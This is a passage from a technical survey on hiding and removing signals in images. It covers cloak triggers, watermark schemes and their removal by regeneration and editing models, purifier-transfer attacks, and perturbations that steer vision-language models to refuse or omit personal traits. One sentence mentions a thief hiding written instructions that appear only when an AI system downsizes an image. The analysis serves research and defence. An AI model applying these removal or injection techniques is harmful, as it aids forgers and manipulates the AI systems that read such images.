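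Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025), in *GuardDoor*, propose real cooperation. An owner sends a photo to the company, which passes it once through an autoencoder and sends it back. The round trip leaves a faint pattern of fine noise that depends on the picture's content, and this pattern is the trigger. Beforehand, the company has fine-tuned its editor's encoder $f_\theta$ to minimise

$$\big\|g(f_\theta(x))-x\big\|^2+\alpha\,\big\|f_\theta(h(x))-f_\theta(x_{\text{tar}})\big\|^2$$

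Here $h(x)$ is the photo after the round trip, $g$ is the editor's decoder, and $x_{\text{tar}}$ is a black picture. The first term keeps the encoder accurate on ordinary photos. The second makes it treat any photo with the trigger as if it were black, so edits of that photo come out black. Zeng and colleagues report that this response survives compression and added noise better than ordinary cloaks do. Protecting a photo takes one pass through a network, with no optimisation for each photo.

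Using the pattern left by an autoencoder's decoder as the trigger has a likely side effect. Image generators also produce their pictures with an autoencoder's decoder. If it is the same autoencoder, those pictures probably carry much the same pattern, and people who tried to edit their own generated pictures would get black squares.

### Fine-tuning the response away

Cooperation is harder when the company publishes its model's weights, because users can then train the model further. Kang, Park and Ahn tested this case in *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (October 2026). They trained the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn pictures cloaked with Mist into a high-contrast pattern. They chose Mist as the trigger so that artists could keep using a tool they already have.

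A cooperating decoder made the cloak much more protective. Protection, measured as the LPIPS between edits of the cloaked and clean versions of a picture, was 0.225 with the ordinary model and 0.751 with the retrained one. The cloak was invisible, with a budget of only 2/255 and an LPIPS of 0.010.

Kang and colleagues then acted as a user trying to remove the response. As with BridgePure, the user makes pairs of clean and cloaked pictures with the public tool, then repeats the company's training procedure with the clean version as the target for each cloaked picture. After a single pass through 73 Monet paintings, protection had dropped to 0.121, below the level of the model that had never had the company's training. The user does this once and can then edit every protected picture, whereas a purifier has to run on each one.

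To make the response harder to remove, they trained the model against simulated versions of this attack. In each round of training, the software runs the attack for a full pass over its own pictures and records the change in the weights. It then applies that change to the model, takes three to five more attack steps, and checks whether cloaked pictures still produce the pattern in the altered model. It uses the result to adjust the weights the company will publish. This took 36 hours on one consumer graphics card.

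| Training before release | Protection at release | After 20 passes of the attack | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With simulated attacks of a full pass | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

Simulating only the first few steps was useless, because real attacks quickly move the weights much further. The full version kept most of its protection, but it makes the model worse for everyone who uses it. The last column shows the typical difference between the new autoencoder's copies of uncloaked pictures and the original autoencoder's copies, which grows from about 7 levels to about 13.

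The 0.622 figure is less reliable than it looks. A second run of the same training ended at 0.495. The attack changed only the encoder, although the company's training had changed part of the decoder too, and nobody adapted the attack to the defence. Twenty passes over 73 paintings is also little training. Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

They also assume that the user can't get an unprotected copy of the autoencoder, since swapping it in would remove the response without any training. Users can already download such a copy for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and every other model published without the response. A company could meet the condition only with a new model that it never released without the response. If it kept the weights on its own servers, users couldn't fine-tune the response away, but the protection would cover only edits made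 through that company's service.

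## Invisible watermarks against regeneration by generative models

A company that retrains its editor to respect cloaks does so for other people, but it adds invisible watermarks for its own use. It puts a faint pattern into every picture its generator makes and later runs its own model, the decoder, to recognise those pictures as AI-generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Before a picture reaches the decoder, a website may compress it, or someone may alter it to pass it off as a photograph.

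### One owner for both ends

Watermarks are the easier case for someone hiding a signal, because that person also builds the model that reads it. Gowal and colleagues train two networks together, an encoder $f$ that marks a picture and a decoder $g$ that detects whether a picture carries the mark.

$$\min_{f,g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

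Here $x$ is a picture, $\tau$ a random everyday change such as a crop or compression, and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong answer. The two terms penalise missed marks and false alarms, and the constraint limits how visible the mark can be. Cloaks optimised over random transformations use the same averaging, but their software can adjust only the pattern, while here the decoder is also trained to read whatever survives the processing. In the hiding game, this means the hider and the decoder share a codebook.

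The message can also be very short. Many systems embed a fixed string of bits and count how many the decoder recovers correctly. With 32 bits, an unmarked picture matches 23 or more by chance about 1% of the time, so a company that accepts a 1% false alarm rate can still recognise its picture when up to nine bits are wrong.

The company can keep the decoder private, so that someone trying to remove the watermark never learns whether the attempt worked. It can also train a better decoder for a watermark already in circulation, which the owner of a cloaked photo can't do.

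There is still a trade-off between robustness, visibility and the number of bits. The SynthID team showed its own members marked and unmarked versions side by side, and aimed for them to pick out the marked one about half the time. Logos, line drawings and pictures with few colours were the hardest to mark invisibly. The averaging also covers only changes that are not meant to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues describe training against a determined opponent as largely unsolved, call perfect security impossible, and aim to make removal difficult and expensive.

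Gowal and colleagues expect platforms, search engines and collectors of training data to run decoders on most of what people share online, so false alarms matter as much here as they do for cloak detectors. They compare systems at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the mark easier to remove, because the preprocessor has to destroy less of it.

### Marks added afterwards and marks in the starting noise

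*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts image watermarks into three kinds. Post-hoc watermarks, such as SynthID, change the pixels of a finished image. The second kind comes from fine-tuning the generator so that every output carries the mark. Stable Signature does this by retraining the part that turns latents into pixels. The third kind hides the mark in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts.

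For the first two kinds, the marked picture is an ordinary picture plus a small pattern, $x_w=x+\delta$. For a mark in the starting noise, nobody makes an unmarked original. A different starting noise gives a different picture, perhaps with the astronaut facing the other way, and both pictures fit the prompt equally well. To read the mark, the company runs the generator backwards to estimate the picture's starting noise, then checks that estimate for the pattern.

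Tree-Ring, an early method of this kind, writes concentric rings into the frequencies of the noise. Gaussian Shading divides the bell curve that the noise is drawn from into equal parts and uses the message to choose which part each value comes from. With two parts, a 0 selects the lower half and a 1 selects the upper half. If the message bits look like fair coin flips, the noise as a whole still follows the bell curve, and the pictures are no worse than unmarked ones.

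Google chose post-hoc watermarking despite that advantage. One encoder works for all of its current and future generators, and engineers can update it or switch it off without changing the generators. Marks in the starting noise would need a separate reader for each generator. Reading them means running the generator backwards, which takes a lot of computation, and images are checked far more often than they are marked. Such marks also can't be added to an existing photograph.

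### The regeneration theorem

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, prove a limit on how well any decoder can read a mark after regeneration. Their procedure turns the marked picture into some other representation, adds noise and reconstructs a picture:

$$\hat{x}=\mathcal{A}\big(\phi(x_w)+\sigma z\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

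$\phi$ may be the encoder of a latent diffusion model, or it may leave the pixels unchanged, as in DiffPure. $\sigma$ is the noise added to each value, and $\mathcal{A}$ is any reconstruction method.

The theorem assumes that $\|x_w-x\|_2\le\Delta$, where the distance between the marked and unmarked pictures is the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixel values. It also assumes a number $L$ such that the two pictures are at most $L\Delta$ apart after $\phi$ is applied to both. The noise must be Gaussian, and its strength must not depend on the picture. A plain pass through an autoencoder removes many marks in practice, but it doesn't meet the last condition, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

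Now give the detector every advantage. It has the original and the marked picture, and only has to decide which of them a regenerated picture came from. After the noise, each candidate is a round cloud of possible values, and the centres of the two clouds are at most $L\Delta$ apart. The clouds differ only along the line joining their centres, so the detector's best evidence is the position along that line. Measured in units of $\sigma$, the problem is to tell two bell curves of width 1 apart when their centres differ by $\mu=L\Delta/\sigma$. Reconstruction can't restore information that the noise destroyed. A detector with a false alarm rate of $\epsilon_1$ therefore has a miss rate of at least

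$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon_1)-\mu\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $t$.

For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold must be 2.33 units above the centre of the unmarked curve. If the mark moves the latent by one standard deviation of the noise, $\mu=1$, the centre of the marked curve is 1.33 units below the threshold, and only 9.2% of the curve lies above the threshold. At $\mu=3$, the centre is 0.67 units above the threshold, and the detector can catch 75% of marked images.

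| Shift divided by noise, $\mu$ | Most it can catch at 1% false alarms | Most it can catch at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 97% |

A secret key doesn't improve these figures, and neither does more computing power. (The written proof divides by $\sigma^2$ in places. That is a slip, since dividing by $\sigma$ gives the curves a width of 1, and the theorem itself has it right.)

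Zhao and colleagues also prove that the mark does little to hinder reconstruction. If a denoiser has probability $\delta$ of failing to recover an unmarked picture, its probability of failing on the marked version is at most $e^{\mu^2}\sqrt{\delta}$. For $\mu=1$ and a failure rate of one in 10,000 on unmarked pictures, this bound is about 2.7%.

### How much noise the guarantee needs

The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests, because $\Delta$ measures the change over the whole picture while $\sigma$ is the noise on a single value. RivaGAN, one of the watermarks the paper tests, typically changes each value by 2.4 levels out of 255 (a PSNR of 40.55 decibels). Over the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 picture, that gives a distance of about 2,100 levels. To reach $\mu=1$ by adding noise to the pixels, the preprocessor would need noise of about 2,100 levels, although pixel values only go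 up to 255. With DiffPure's noise of 41 levels, $\mu$ is about 50, and the theorem does not rule out reliable detection.

Working in a latent space helps if the encoder shrinks the mark. The strongest noise in the experiments was 0.57 per latent value, where values typically have a size of about 1. For $\mu=1$, the mark must then shift the latent's 16,384 values by no more than 0.0045 each on average. Zhao and colleagues found that encoders shrink existing marks substantially, but they point out that $L$ could be far above 1 for a mark designed to exploit the encoder's sensitivity, which is how most cloaks work. A preprocessor could counter such a mark by adding the noise to the pixels instead.

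In the experiments, regeneration did much better than the guarantee requires. On 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures, it removed more than 99% of the marks made by three of the four methods. Only a diffusion model with a lot of noise could remove the marks made by the fourth, StegaStamp. StegaStamp changes a typical pixel value by about 10 levels, compared with 2 to 3 for the others, so it resists removal better but visibly blurs the picture.

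The gap between theorem and experiment probably comes from the decoders. The ideal detector has the original picture, which real decoders lack. The decoders in the experiment also looked for fine detail that reconstruction replaces, since nobody had trained them on regenerated pictures. A decoder built for regenerated pictures could do better, because noise of this strength leaves room for thousands of bits by the Gaussian capacity formula. VINE, a later mark that sits in a picture's coarse patterns, supports this. Pleimling and colleagues put pictures marked with VINE through DiffPure and through the autoencoder version of Zhao and colleagues' method, and the decoder still recognised 99.1% and 97.6% of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. VINE's changes are about 3 levels per value, so a mark that is hard to see can survive some regeneration.

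### Marks that change the picture itself

The theorem compares a marked picture with a nearby unmarked one, but when the mark is placed in the starting noise, there is no nearby unmarked picture. Zhao and colleagues tested Tree-Ring, which marks pictures this way, as a possible answer to their result. After regeneration with two autoencoders and a diffusion model, the decoder recognised between 99.4% and 100% of the marked pictures. They call such marks semantic because the picture differs visibly from the one the generator would otherwise have made, but its content remains suitable.

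These marks have fared worse in later tests. Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*, compared removal methods on six marks built into Stable Diffusion 2.1, five of them in the starting noise. At a 1% false alarm rate, decoders recognised on average 97% of untouched pictures and 51% of those regenerated with FLUX. Some of the marks resisted regeneration, while others largely disappeared.

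The paper's own method replaces part of the latent's frequency content. It reduced recognition of the Tree-Ring watermark to 0.1%, but the picture's PSNR fell to 19.4. The rings occupy a small, predictable region, so they were easy to erase without redrawing the whole picture. Gaussian Shading, which spreads its message over the whole latent, survived nearly every method in the comparison. Only rotation and a tool called UnMarker had some success against it, and both badly degraded the picture.

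Aistov and colleagues assume an opponent who knows the underlying generator and can query the decoder. They used recognition rates to pick a setting for each mark, which isn't possible when the mark is unknown and the decoder is private. Cao and colleagues assume a preprocessor that has a public image generator but doesn't know which kind of mark is present and gets no feedback from the decoder. Their method, MarkNull, weakens a statistical link that remains between a finished picture's latent and its starting noise, while keeping the content. Across nine marks of all three kinds, the decoders then got 53.14% of the bits right on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For a 32-bit mark that is about 17 bits, fewer than the 23 needed for detection at a 1% false alarm rate.

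Cao and colleagues also built a detector for pictures that MarkNull has processed. A company could use it to flag cleaned pictures as suspicious, but only for known removal methods, as with LightShed and cloaks.

### Any picture of equal quality

Watermarks in the content itself, including text, have a more general problem. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the output's quality, and weak if it resists only a specified list of changes. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

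The preprocessor needs a way to judge whether an output is a good answer to the prompt, which Zhang and colleagues call a quality oracle. It also needs a perturbation oracle, which makes small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality. For text, this can be a small public language model that rewrites a few words at a time. The preprocessor repeatedly makes a change and keeps it only if the quality holds up, which produces a random walk among good answers. If the walk can reach most of those answers, then after enough steps the result depends little on the starting point.

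A watermark with few false alarms can mark only a small share of all good answers, because otherwise it would flag unrelated work. So a random walk that runs until its position no longer depends on its starting point will usually end on an unmarked answer. This holds whatever the details of the mark, even if the decoder depends on a secret key. The preprocessor can use a weaker model than the one that produced the output, since judging an essay is easier than writing it.

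Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks. They measured detection strength as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a text scores above the average for unmarked text. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. The average z-scores fell from 6.24 to 1.63, from 8.21 to 1.46 and from 3.54 to 0.75, all below that lenient threshold. GPT-4 compared each rewritten text with the original on a scale from –1 to 1, where 0 is a tie, and the averages were between –0.07 and –0.09. The method also removed two image watermarks with minor loss of quality.

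The assumptions are plausible for essays, since a student can hand in any of many essays that would get the same grade. They fit pictures less well in some cases, because a forger who wants one particular image can't accept a different one that is equally good. A forger faking a photograph of an event has more freedom, because the prompt already contains most of what matters. The walk must also reach most good answers in a reasonable number of steps, which is harder to establish for pictures than for text. If a prompt has only one good answer, the theorem doesn't apply, but the generator also has no room to hide a mark.

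According to the paper, even a weak watermark can keep generated pictures out of training sets if nobody has tried to remove it, and it can make misuse less convenient.

### Marks that nobody can detect without the key

Other theoretical work favours the hider. Some watermarks for generators are undetectable, meaning that telling marked outputs from unmarked ones without the key would take an infeasible amount of computation. This relaxes Cachin's definition of perfect security, which requires the two distributions to be identical. A generator's own sampling procedure defines the distribution of its outputs, so it can achieve undetectability more easily than someone hiding a message in a photograph, and the square root law doesn't limit it.

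One such method for images is the PRC (pseudorandom code) watermark. It chooses the signs of the starting noise from a codeword that looks like coin flips to anyone without the key. Because no practical test can tell the difference, the watermark can't noticeably lower the images' average quality. The code also corrects errors, so the decoder can tolerate a noisy estimate of the starting noise.

These guarantees don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because they concern detection and the theorem concerns removal. Someone who generates a picture with a marked model knows that it carries a mark, and can process the picture to remove the mark without detecting it first. Undetectability helps more against someone who wants to learn the pattern, perhaps to forge it on other pictures. If a mark adds the same pattern to every picture, an outsider can estimate that pattern from a large enough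 collection.

Gowal and colleagues warn that watermarks in the starting noise can reduce the diversity of generated images, which is very hard to test for. Measures of average quality don't reveal this loss. If a company uses one key for many images, their starting noises have something in common, and images generated from the same prompt may vary less than they should.

### Image models told to denoise

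In a study that appeared at the 2026 SaTML security conference, Pleimling and colleagues told general image-editing models to denoise pictures. Their eight case studies cover six protection schemes. Three are watermarks (PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring) and two are cloaks (UnGANable and Mist). The sixth, SIREN, is a coating designed to pass from training pictures into the outputs of any model fine-tuned on them, so that an artist can prove the training took place.

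Four of the case studies compare the general models with specialised removers. The table gives the share of pictures in which the decoder still found the signal, so a lower figure means the preprocessor removed the signal more often. For SIREN, the pictures are the outputs of the fine-tuned model. FLUX is one of the publicly available editors. The specialised tool is the autoencoder method from Zhao and colleagues, except for Tree-Ring, where it is UnMarker without cropping.

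| Signal | Not cleaned | DiffPure | Specialised tool | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRC | 100% | 28% | 31% | 26% |
| VINE | 100% | 99% | 98% | 88% |
| SIREN | 100% | 10% | 59% | 2% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | – | 96% | 79% |

FLUX beat the other tools in every row, though its lead on PRC was small. It also kept the PRC pictures much closer to the originals than DiffPure did (28.0 decibels against 21.7). OpenAI's GPT-4o image model did better than FLUX on Tree-Ring, at 68%. When Pleimling and colleagues ran GPT-4o on PRC pictures that FLUX had failed to clean, the combined figure fell to 6%. The PRC result shows that undetectability contributes little to robustness. But it can't show that PRC is weaker than Gaussian Shading, because the decoder was set to one false alarm in 100,000, which makes a mark easier to lose than the 1% that Aistov and colleagues used.

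The specialised tool UnMarker outperformed GPT-4o in at least one comparison. The version of UnMarker that also crops up to 10% of the picture reduced recognition of the Tree-Ring watermark to 18%, compared with 56% for GPT-4o with cropping.

Pleimling and colleagues compared how well Mist is removed by FLUX and by INSIGHT, which uses a photograph of the cloaked picture as a guide to what people see. They fine-tuned a generator on 19 cleaned Van Gogh paintings and used a classifier to identify the style of its outputs. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three styles for 75% of outputs after FLUX, 48% after INSIGHT and 1% without cleaning. The Glaze team's objections to IMPRESS, about famous painters and the CLIP measure, also apply here.

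General models beat LightShed in the user study of Mist, which doesn't rely on the classifier but covers photos of cats and had only 21 participants. GPT-4o's cleaned copies also beat Noisy Upscaling in that study. For more than 80% of pairs, participants judged that pictures based on GPT-4o's copies fit the subject better than pictures based on photos that had never been cloaked. This suggests that GPT-4o redraws and improves a picture instead of restoring it, which may help a forger but would be worse for someone who wants the original photo back.

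The claim that this takes no adaptation to the scheme needs a qualification, because the results for each case study come from the best of eight prompts. On UnGANable, the success rate ranged from 63% to 78% across prompts, with an average of 69%. Choosing the best prompt requires seeing the decoder's answers or the edited faces. An owner who keeps the decoder private is therefore better protected than the table suggests, but a forger who can see the result can try all eight prompts.

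Larger and newer models generally removed watermarks more effectively, with exceptions. Stable Diffusion XL reduced recognition of the PRC watermark to zero, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3 left it at 26%. XL also changed the pictures more, which may explain its success.

### A watermark lost at the edge

VINE's watermark resists regeneration, but Pleimling and colleagues noticed that it left faint visible traces along the borders of pictures. When they cropped 0.7% of each picture, a strip one or two pixels wide on each side, and resized the rest to the original dimensions, the decoder recognised the watermark in only 6.6% of the pictures.

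They conclude that the mark depends on edge pixels, and the visible traces support this. But the resize also moves all the other pixels very slightly, and some decoders fail when the picture is misaligned with the grid they expect. Painting over the border without resizing would distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, VINE's makers could probably fix the weakness by including such crops in training, since they control the decoder.

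### Putting the denoiser into the optimisation

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make the signals survive by including the denoiser when computing them. For UnGANable, they took 17 photos whose cloaks Stable Diffusion XL had removed and computed new cloaks, running the same model after every optimisation step so that the next step would account for its effect. Only three of the new cloaks (17%) survived. The score being optimised, which normally keeps rising, stopped improving after four steps. For SIREN, the same approach left recognition at zero after cleaning.

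These are small experiments with one way of combining the two, but their results are consistent with the earlier failure to optimise a cloak through DiffPure. The SIREN result is more discouraging for watermarks because SIREN has its own decoder. It doesn't show what would happen if somebody trained an encoder and decoder together on regenerated pictures from the beginning.

### Contests and SynthID

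In 2024 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference ran a contest called Erasing the Invisible, in which entrants tried to remove watermarks. Entrants in one track knew which watermarking method they faced, and those in the other did not. The winning team reported removing 95.7% of the marks with little loss of quality, so withholding the method gave the watermarks little protection in this contest.

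Outsiders have more difficulty testing deployed systems because they lack the encoder and usually the decoder. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, with other post-hoc marks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O missed the fewest marks on average across a wide range of ordinary transformations, and human raters found its marks the least visible. The system's makers ran these tests, using changes that it was built to withstand.

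Cao and colleagues tested SynthID-Image in 2026 on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator, using Google's Gemini assistant as the detector. The mark survived a simple pass through an autoencoder, but it failed on all 20 pictures after MarkNull and after a faster version that takes half a second per picture. The pictures kept their quality. These results are strong evidence that removal usually works, since a method with a success rate below 86% would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on all 20. They provide little evidence about other generators or later versions of the mark.

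Public access to the detector also matters. In 2025 Google described its verification service as open to trusted testers, and Gowal and colleagues list limits on the number of queries among their protections. If an assistant tells anyone whether a picture carries the mark, the public can check suspicious pictures, but someone trying to remove the mark can also find out when they have succeeded.

### Signals that survive purifiers

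A hider who only wants to make a model go wrong can exploit weaknesses in purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes perturbations that the hider optimises through one purifier and then sends through others without access to them. The first purifier was a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. The attack averaged its gradients over five random runs, kept every pixel change within 4/255 and took 2.3 minutes per picture.

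The targets were eight purifiers, including a simple averaging filter, JPEG compression and DiffPure, each followed by the same image classifier. On 500 pictures, perturbations that ignored purification still fooled the classifier in 16.5% of cases on average. Those optimised through the surrogate fooled it in 79.5%. DiffPure let through 6.0% of the former and 63.6% of the latter. (The paper's headline average of 80.4% also counts a classifier with no purifier.)

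The paper traces this to pixels that purifiers leave sensitive. To find them, it adds small random changes to a picture and records where the purifier's output still varies with those changes. The sensitive positions overlap between every pair of the eight purifiers, despite their different designs. A strong purifier leaves few of them, so a perturbation optimised through it has to use positions that other purifiers probably leave sensitive too. A perturbation optimised through a weak purifier relies on positions that a stronger one cleans. Only 7.4% of perturbations optimised through the averaging filter got past DiffPure. A preprocessor who picks one of several purifiers at random therefore gains less than one might expect.

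These attacks had an easier task than the cloaks that failed when their makers optimised them through a purifier. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the hider knew the classifier exactly. Spoiling a generated picture or delivering a message that a decoder can read is harder, and so is steering a classifier to one chosen label. Even without a purifier, perturbations aimed at a chosen label almost never transferred between ordinary classifiers at a budget of 4/255. So a preprocessor can't rely on purification to keep a classifier accurate against a hider who plans for it, but the same hider may still be unable to make the model do something specific.

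## Images that instruct vision-language models

A vision-language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. Someone can therefore hide a signal in the picture to get a particular kind of answer. The owner of a photo can add a perturbation that discourages the model from stating a person's age or race, but JPEG compression wears the perturbation away. Preprocessing can also create the signal, as when a thief alters a picture so that a written instruction appears only once the system shrinks it for the model.

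The model's encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a projector converts these into the same form as the vectors that represent words. A language model then processes the picture and word vectors together. At each layer, it computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, for every position in the sequence, and it picks the next word from the hidden state at the last position.

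### How paired answers become a pixel pattern

When asked to "describe this image", a vision-language model can answer that it shows a young Asian woman with brown eyes. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this for five traits: age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. They treat it as two problems, because models mention these traits unprompted when describing a picture and also state them when asked directly. For direct questions, they want the model to refuse.

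For each problem they start from pairs of answers about the same picture. In a description pair, one answer mentions a person on a park bench, and the other adds the person's age, race and eye colour. In a refusal pair, one answer declines the question and the other answers it. There are 4,397 description pairs and 4,526 refusal pairs, all from Safe-LLaVA, a public training set that includes rewritten answers without the traits. The software runs every answer through the model, records the hidden states and averages the differences:

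$$v^\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[H^\ell(y^+)-H^\ell(y^-)\big]$$

$H^\ell(y)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, averaged over the words of answer $y$. Subtracting $H^\ell(y^-)$, for the revealing answer, from $H^\ell(y^+)$, for the private one, gives the steering vector $v^\ell$. Both answers describe the same scene, so the subtraction cancels shared details such as the bench and leaves the difference between revealing and not revealing. If a hidden state had only two numbers, and private answers averaged $(2,1)$ while revealing ones averaged $(5,1)$, the steering vector would be $(-3,0)$.

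Adding this vector to the hidden states while a model runs does change its answers, but a photo's owner has no access to the models that strangers run. PrivMark instead looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the photo $x$ cause the same shift by itself:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\sum_{\ell}\cos\big(H^\ell(x+\delta)-H^\ell(x),\;v^\ell\big)$$

The hidden states here are the ones the model has just before it starts to answer. The cosine is 1 when the shift points the same way as the steering vector and 0 when it is at right angles to it. In the two-number example, a perturbation that moves the state by $(-1,0)$ scores 1, and one that moves it by $(-1,-1)$ scores 0.71. The software finds $\delta$ with the same kind of small signed steps used to make cloaks. It takes 100 steps, which run in about 12 to 15 seconds per photo on a data-centre graphics card.

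The steering vectors for descriptions and refusals are nearly orthogonal in all three models the team examined. Pushing along one therefore has almost no effect along the other, so the objective needs a separate term for each.

The objective also penalises movement at right angles to the steering vector. The cosine ignores the length of the shift, so a long shift with a middling cosine can include a lot of this unwanted movement, which the penalty limits. The paper's stated reason for the penalty is that the cosine doesn't register such movement, but this is incorrect, since the movement lowered the score to 0.71 in the example.

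A small network supplies the pattern that the optimisation starts from. The network produces almost the same pattern for every photo, with 93.6% of the energy along a single direction, so an outsider who collects enough protected photos might be able to estimate the shared part and subtract it. Xing and colleagues did not test this, and they leave open how well PrivMark would withstand someone who optimises against it.

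### Compression, and one photo for two purposes

The test set contains 400 photos of people. For each photo, the model gets three requests for a description and one direct question about a trait. Suppression is the percentage drop in words that reveal a trait, compared with the same model's answers about the unprotected photo. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model, with a budget of 26/255.

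| Processing of the protected photo | Suppression in descriptions | Refusals of direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Resize to 0.9 of original size | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 50.5% | 44.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 29.4% | 23.7% |

LLaVA-1.5 refuses only 2.8% of direct questions about clean photos, so the refusals that remain after strong compression still show some protection. But even light compression, at quality 90, removes more than a third of the refusals. Xing and colleagues regard quality 50 as a deliberate removal attempt rather than a platform default, since it visibly degrades the picture. That is fair, but it leaves out the settings between 50 and 90, including quality 75, which many websites use.

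Refusals may be more fragile because their perturbation acts only on the last position before the answer starts, while the perturbation for descriptions acts on every position from the start of the image to the end of the question.

The resize test was also very mild, with a scale factor of 0.9. The network that supplies the starting pattern works on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a phone photo. Someone posting a full-size photo would need a pattern that survives a much larger reduction.

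The table's two columns come from different perturbations, each optimised for one purpose, and a posted photo can carry only one of them. A joint perturbation on LLaVA-1.5 achieved 47.8% suppression and 53.2% refusals before compression. The paper gives no JPEG results for the joint version, which is probably the one a photo's owner would want.

Results on other models should be discounted similarly. PrivMark reached 69.4% suppression on Qwen2.5-VL, but random noise with the same budget reached 44.9% without any steering. That budget, 26 levels per pixel value, is more than three times the 8 that most cloaks use, and Qwen2.5-VL's output evidently includes less about people when the image is noisy. On LLaVA-1.5, the same noise reached only 1.5%, so nearly all of PrivMark's effect there comes from steering. The paper's highest figure, 85.9% on InternVL3, also comes mostly from steering, since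 noise reached 7.0% on that model.

Gender was the hardest trait to hide. Suppression on LLaVA-1.5 was 23.3% for gender and about 72% for race, eye colour and weight. A model can describe a scene without mentioning anyone's eyes, but it needs a noun or pronoun to refer to a person, and in English these usually reveal gender.

The perturbation also makes the model worse at questions unrelated to personal traits. On OK-VQA, a set of general questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 answered 62.3% correctly with clean pictures, 58.1% with the refusal perturbation, 47.6% with the description perturbation and 43.6% with the joint perturbation. The objective contains no term for ordinary questions, so only the perturbation budget limits the damage.

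A smaller perturbation budget would help there. Refusals on LLaVA-1.5 already level off at 75 to 80% with a budget of 8/255. Suppressing descriptions takes the larger budget, since suppression rises sharply only from 16/255.

### Making the model refuse everything

ImageProtector, from *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), optimises a photo to make the exact words of a stock refusal, such as an apology that the model can't help, as likely as possible. It doesn't use hidden states. The owner doesn't know what a stranger will ask, so a language model writes up to 50 sample questions and the software averages over them. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, six open models refused on average 86% of questions about the protected pictures when the software used general sample questions, and 95% when the owner guessed the exact question.

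The models also refused 84% of questions that didn't concern the picture, such as what ignorance of rules is likely to lead to. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about the pictures fell from 92% to 3%. This may suit an owner who wants no machine to read the photo, but a blind friend who uses an assistant to describe it will also get a refusal. When Xing and colleagues ran ImageProtector on their own three models, OK-VQA accuracy was 27 to 49%, compared with 45 to 58% for PrivMark.

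Very light processing removes nearly all of ImageProtector's effect. Adding random noise, typically about 5 levels out of 255, cut refusals on LLaVA-1.5 from over 90% to nearly zero. One step of DiffPure cut them to below 20%, and two steps to nearly zero, while adding 8 to 13% to the computing time. Adversarial training of the model left refusals at about 60%.

Shao and colleagues stress that these countermeasures also lower the model's accuracy, from 92% to about 80% for noise and 78% for two steps of DiffPure. Someone extracting information from thousands of scraped photos would accept that loss, because accuracy on protected photos is otherwise 3%. The 80% and 78% figures come from clean pictures that went through the same processing, so accuracy on protected pictures may be somewhat lower.

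Another method, VIP (2025), hides regions of a picture that someone has marked with boxes. In Xing and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5, VIP achieved 98.7% suppression, while blurring the whole picture achieved 1.5%. But with VIP, the new descriptions shared almost no words with the old ones, because the boxes covered most of each picture. Safe-LLaVA retrains the model on answers without the traits. This doesn't alter the photo, but whoever runs the model has to cooperate.

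### Models the owner never saw

Xing and colleagues computed perturbations on LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL and each time gave the perturbed photos, without further changes, to seven other models. The perturbations caused more suppression than random noise in all 14 combinations, by 2.3 to 36.6 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The two largest gains were on InternVL3, an open model.

The gains on commercial models were smaller. PrivMark perturbations computed on LLaVA-1.5 produced 20.3% suppression on GPT-4o, compared with 13.2% for noise. The figures were 5.7% and –1.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 24.0% and 21.4% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. ImageProtector reached 29.5% suppression on GPT-4o, but it also reduced the model's accuracy more. GPT-4o's OK-VQA accuracy was 73.4% on clean pictures, 62.9% with PrivMark and 51.8% with ImageProtector.

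The steering directions seem to transfer between models better than the pixels do. Vectors extracted separately from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had a cosine similarity above 0.7 at every layer, though this is less surprising because the two models share a language backbone. A different encoder turns the same pixels into a different shift, which no longer lines up with the steering vector. Optimising one perturbation through several encoders might help, as it does for some cloaks.

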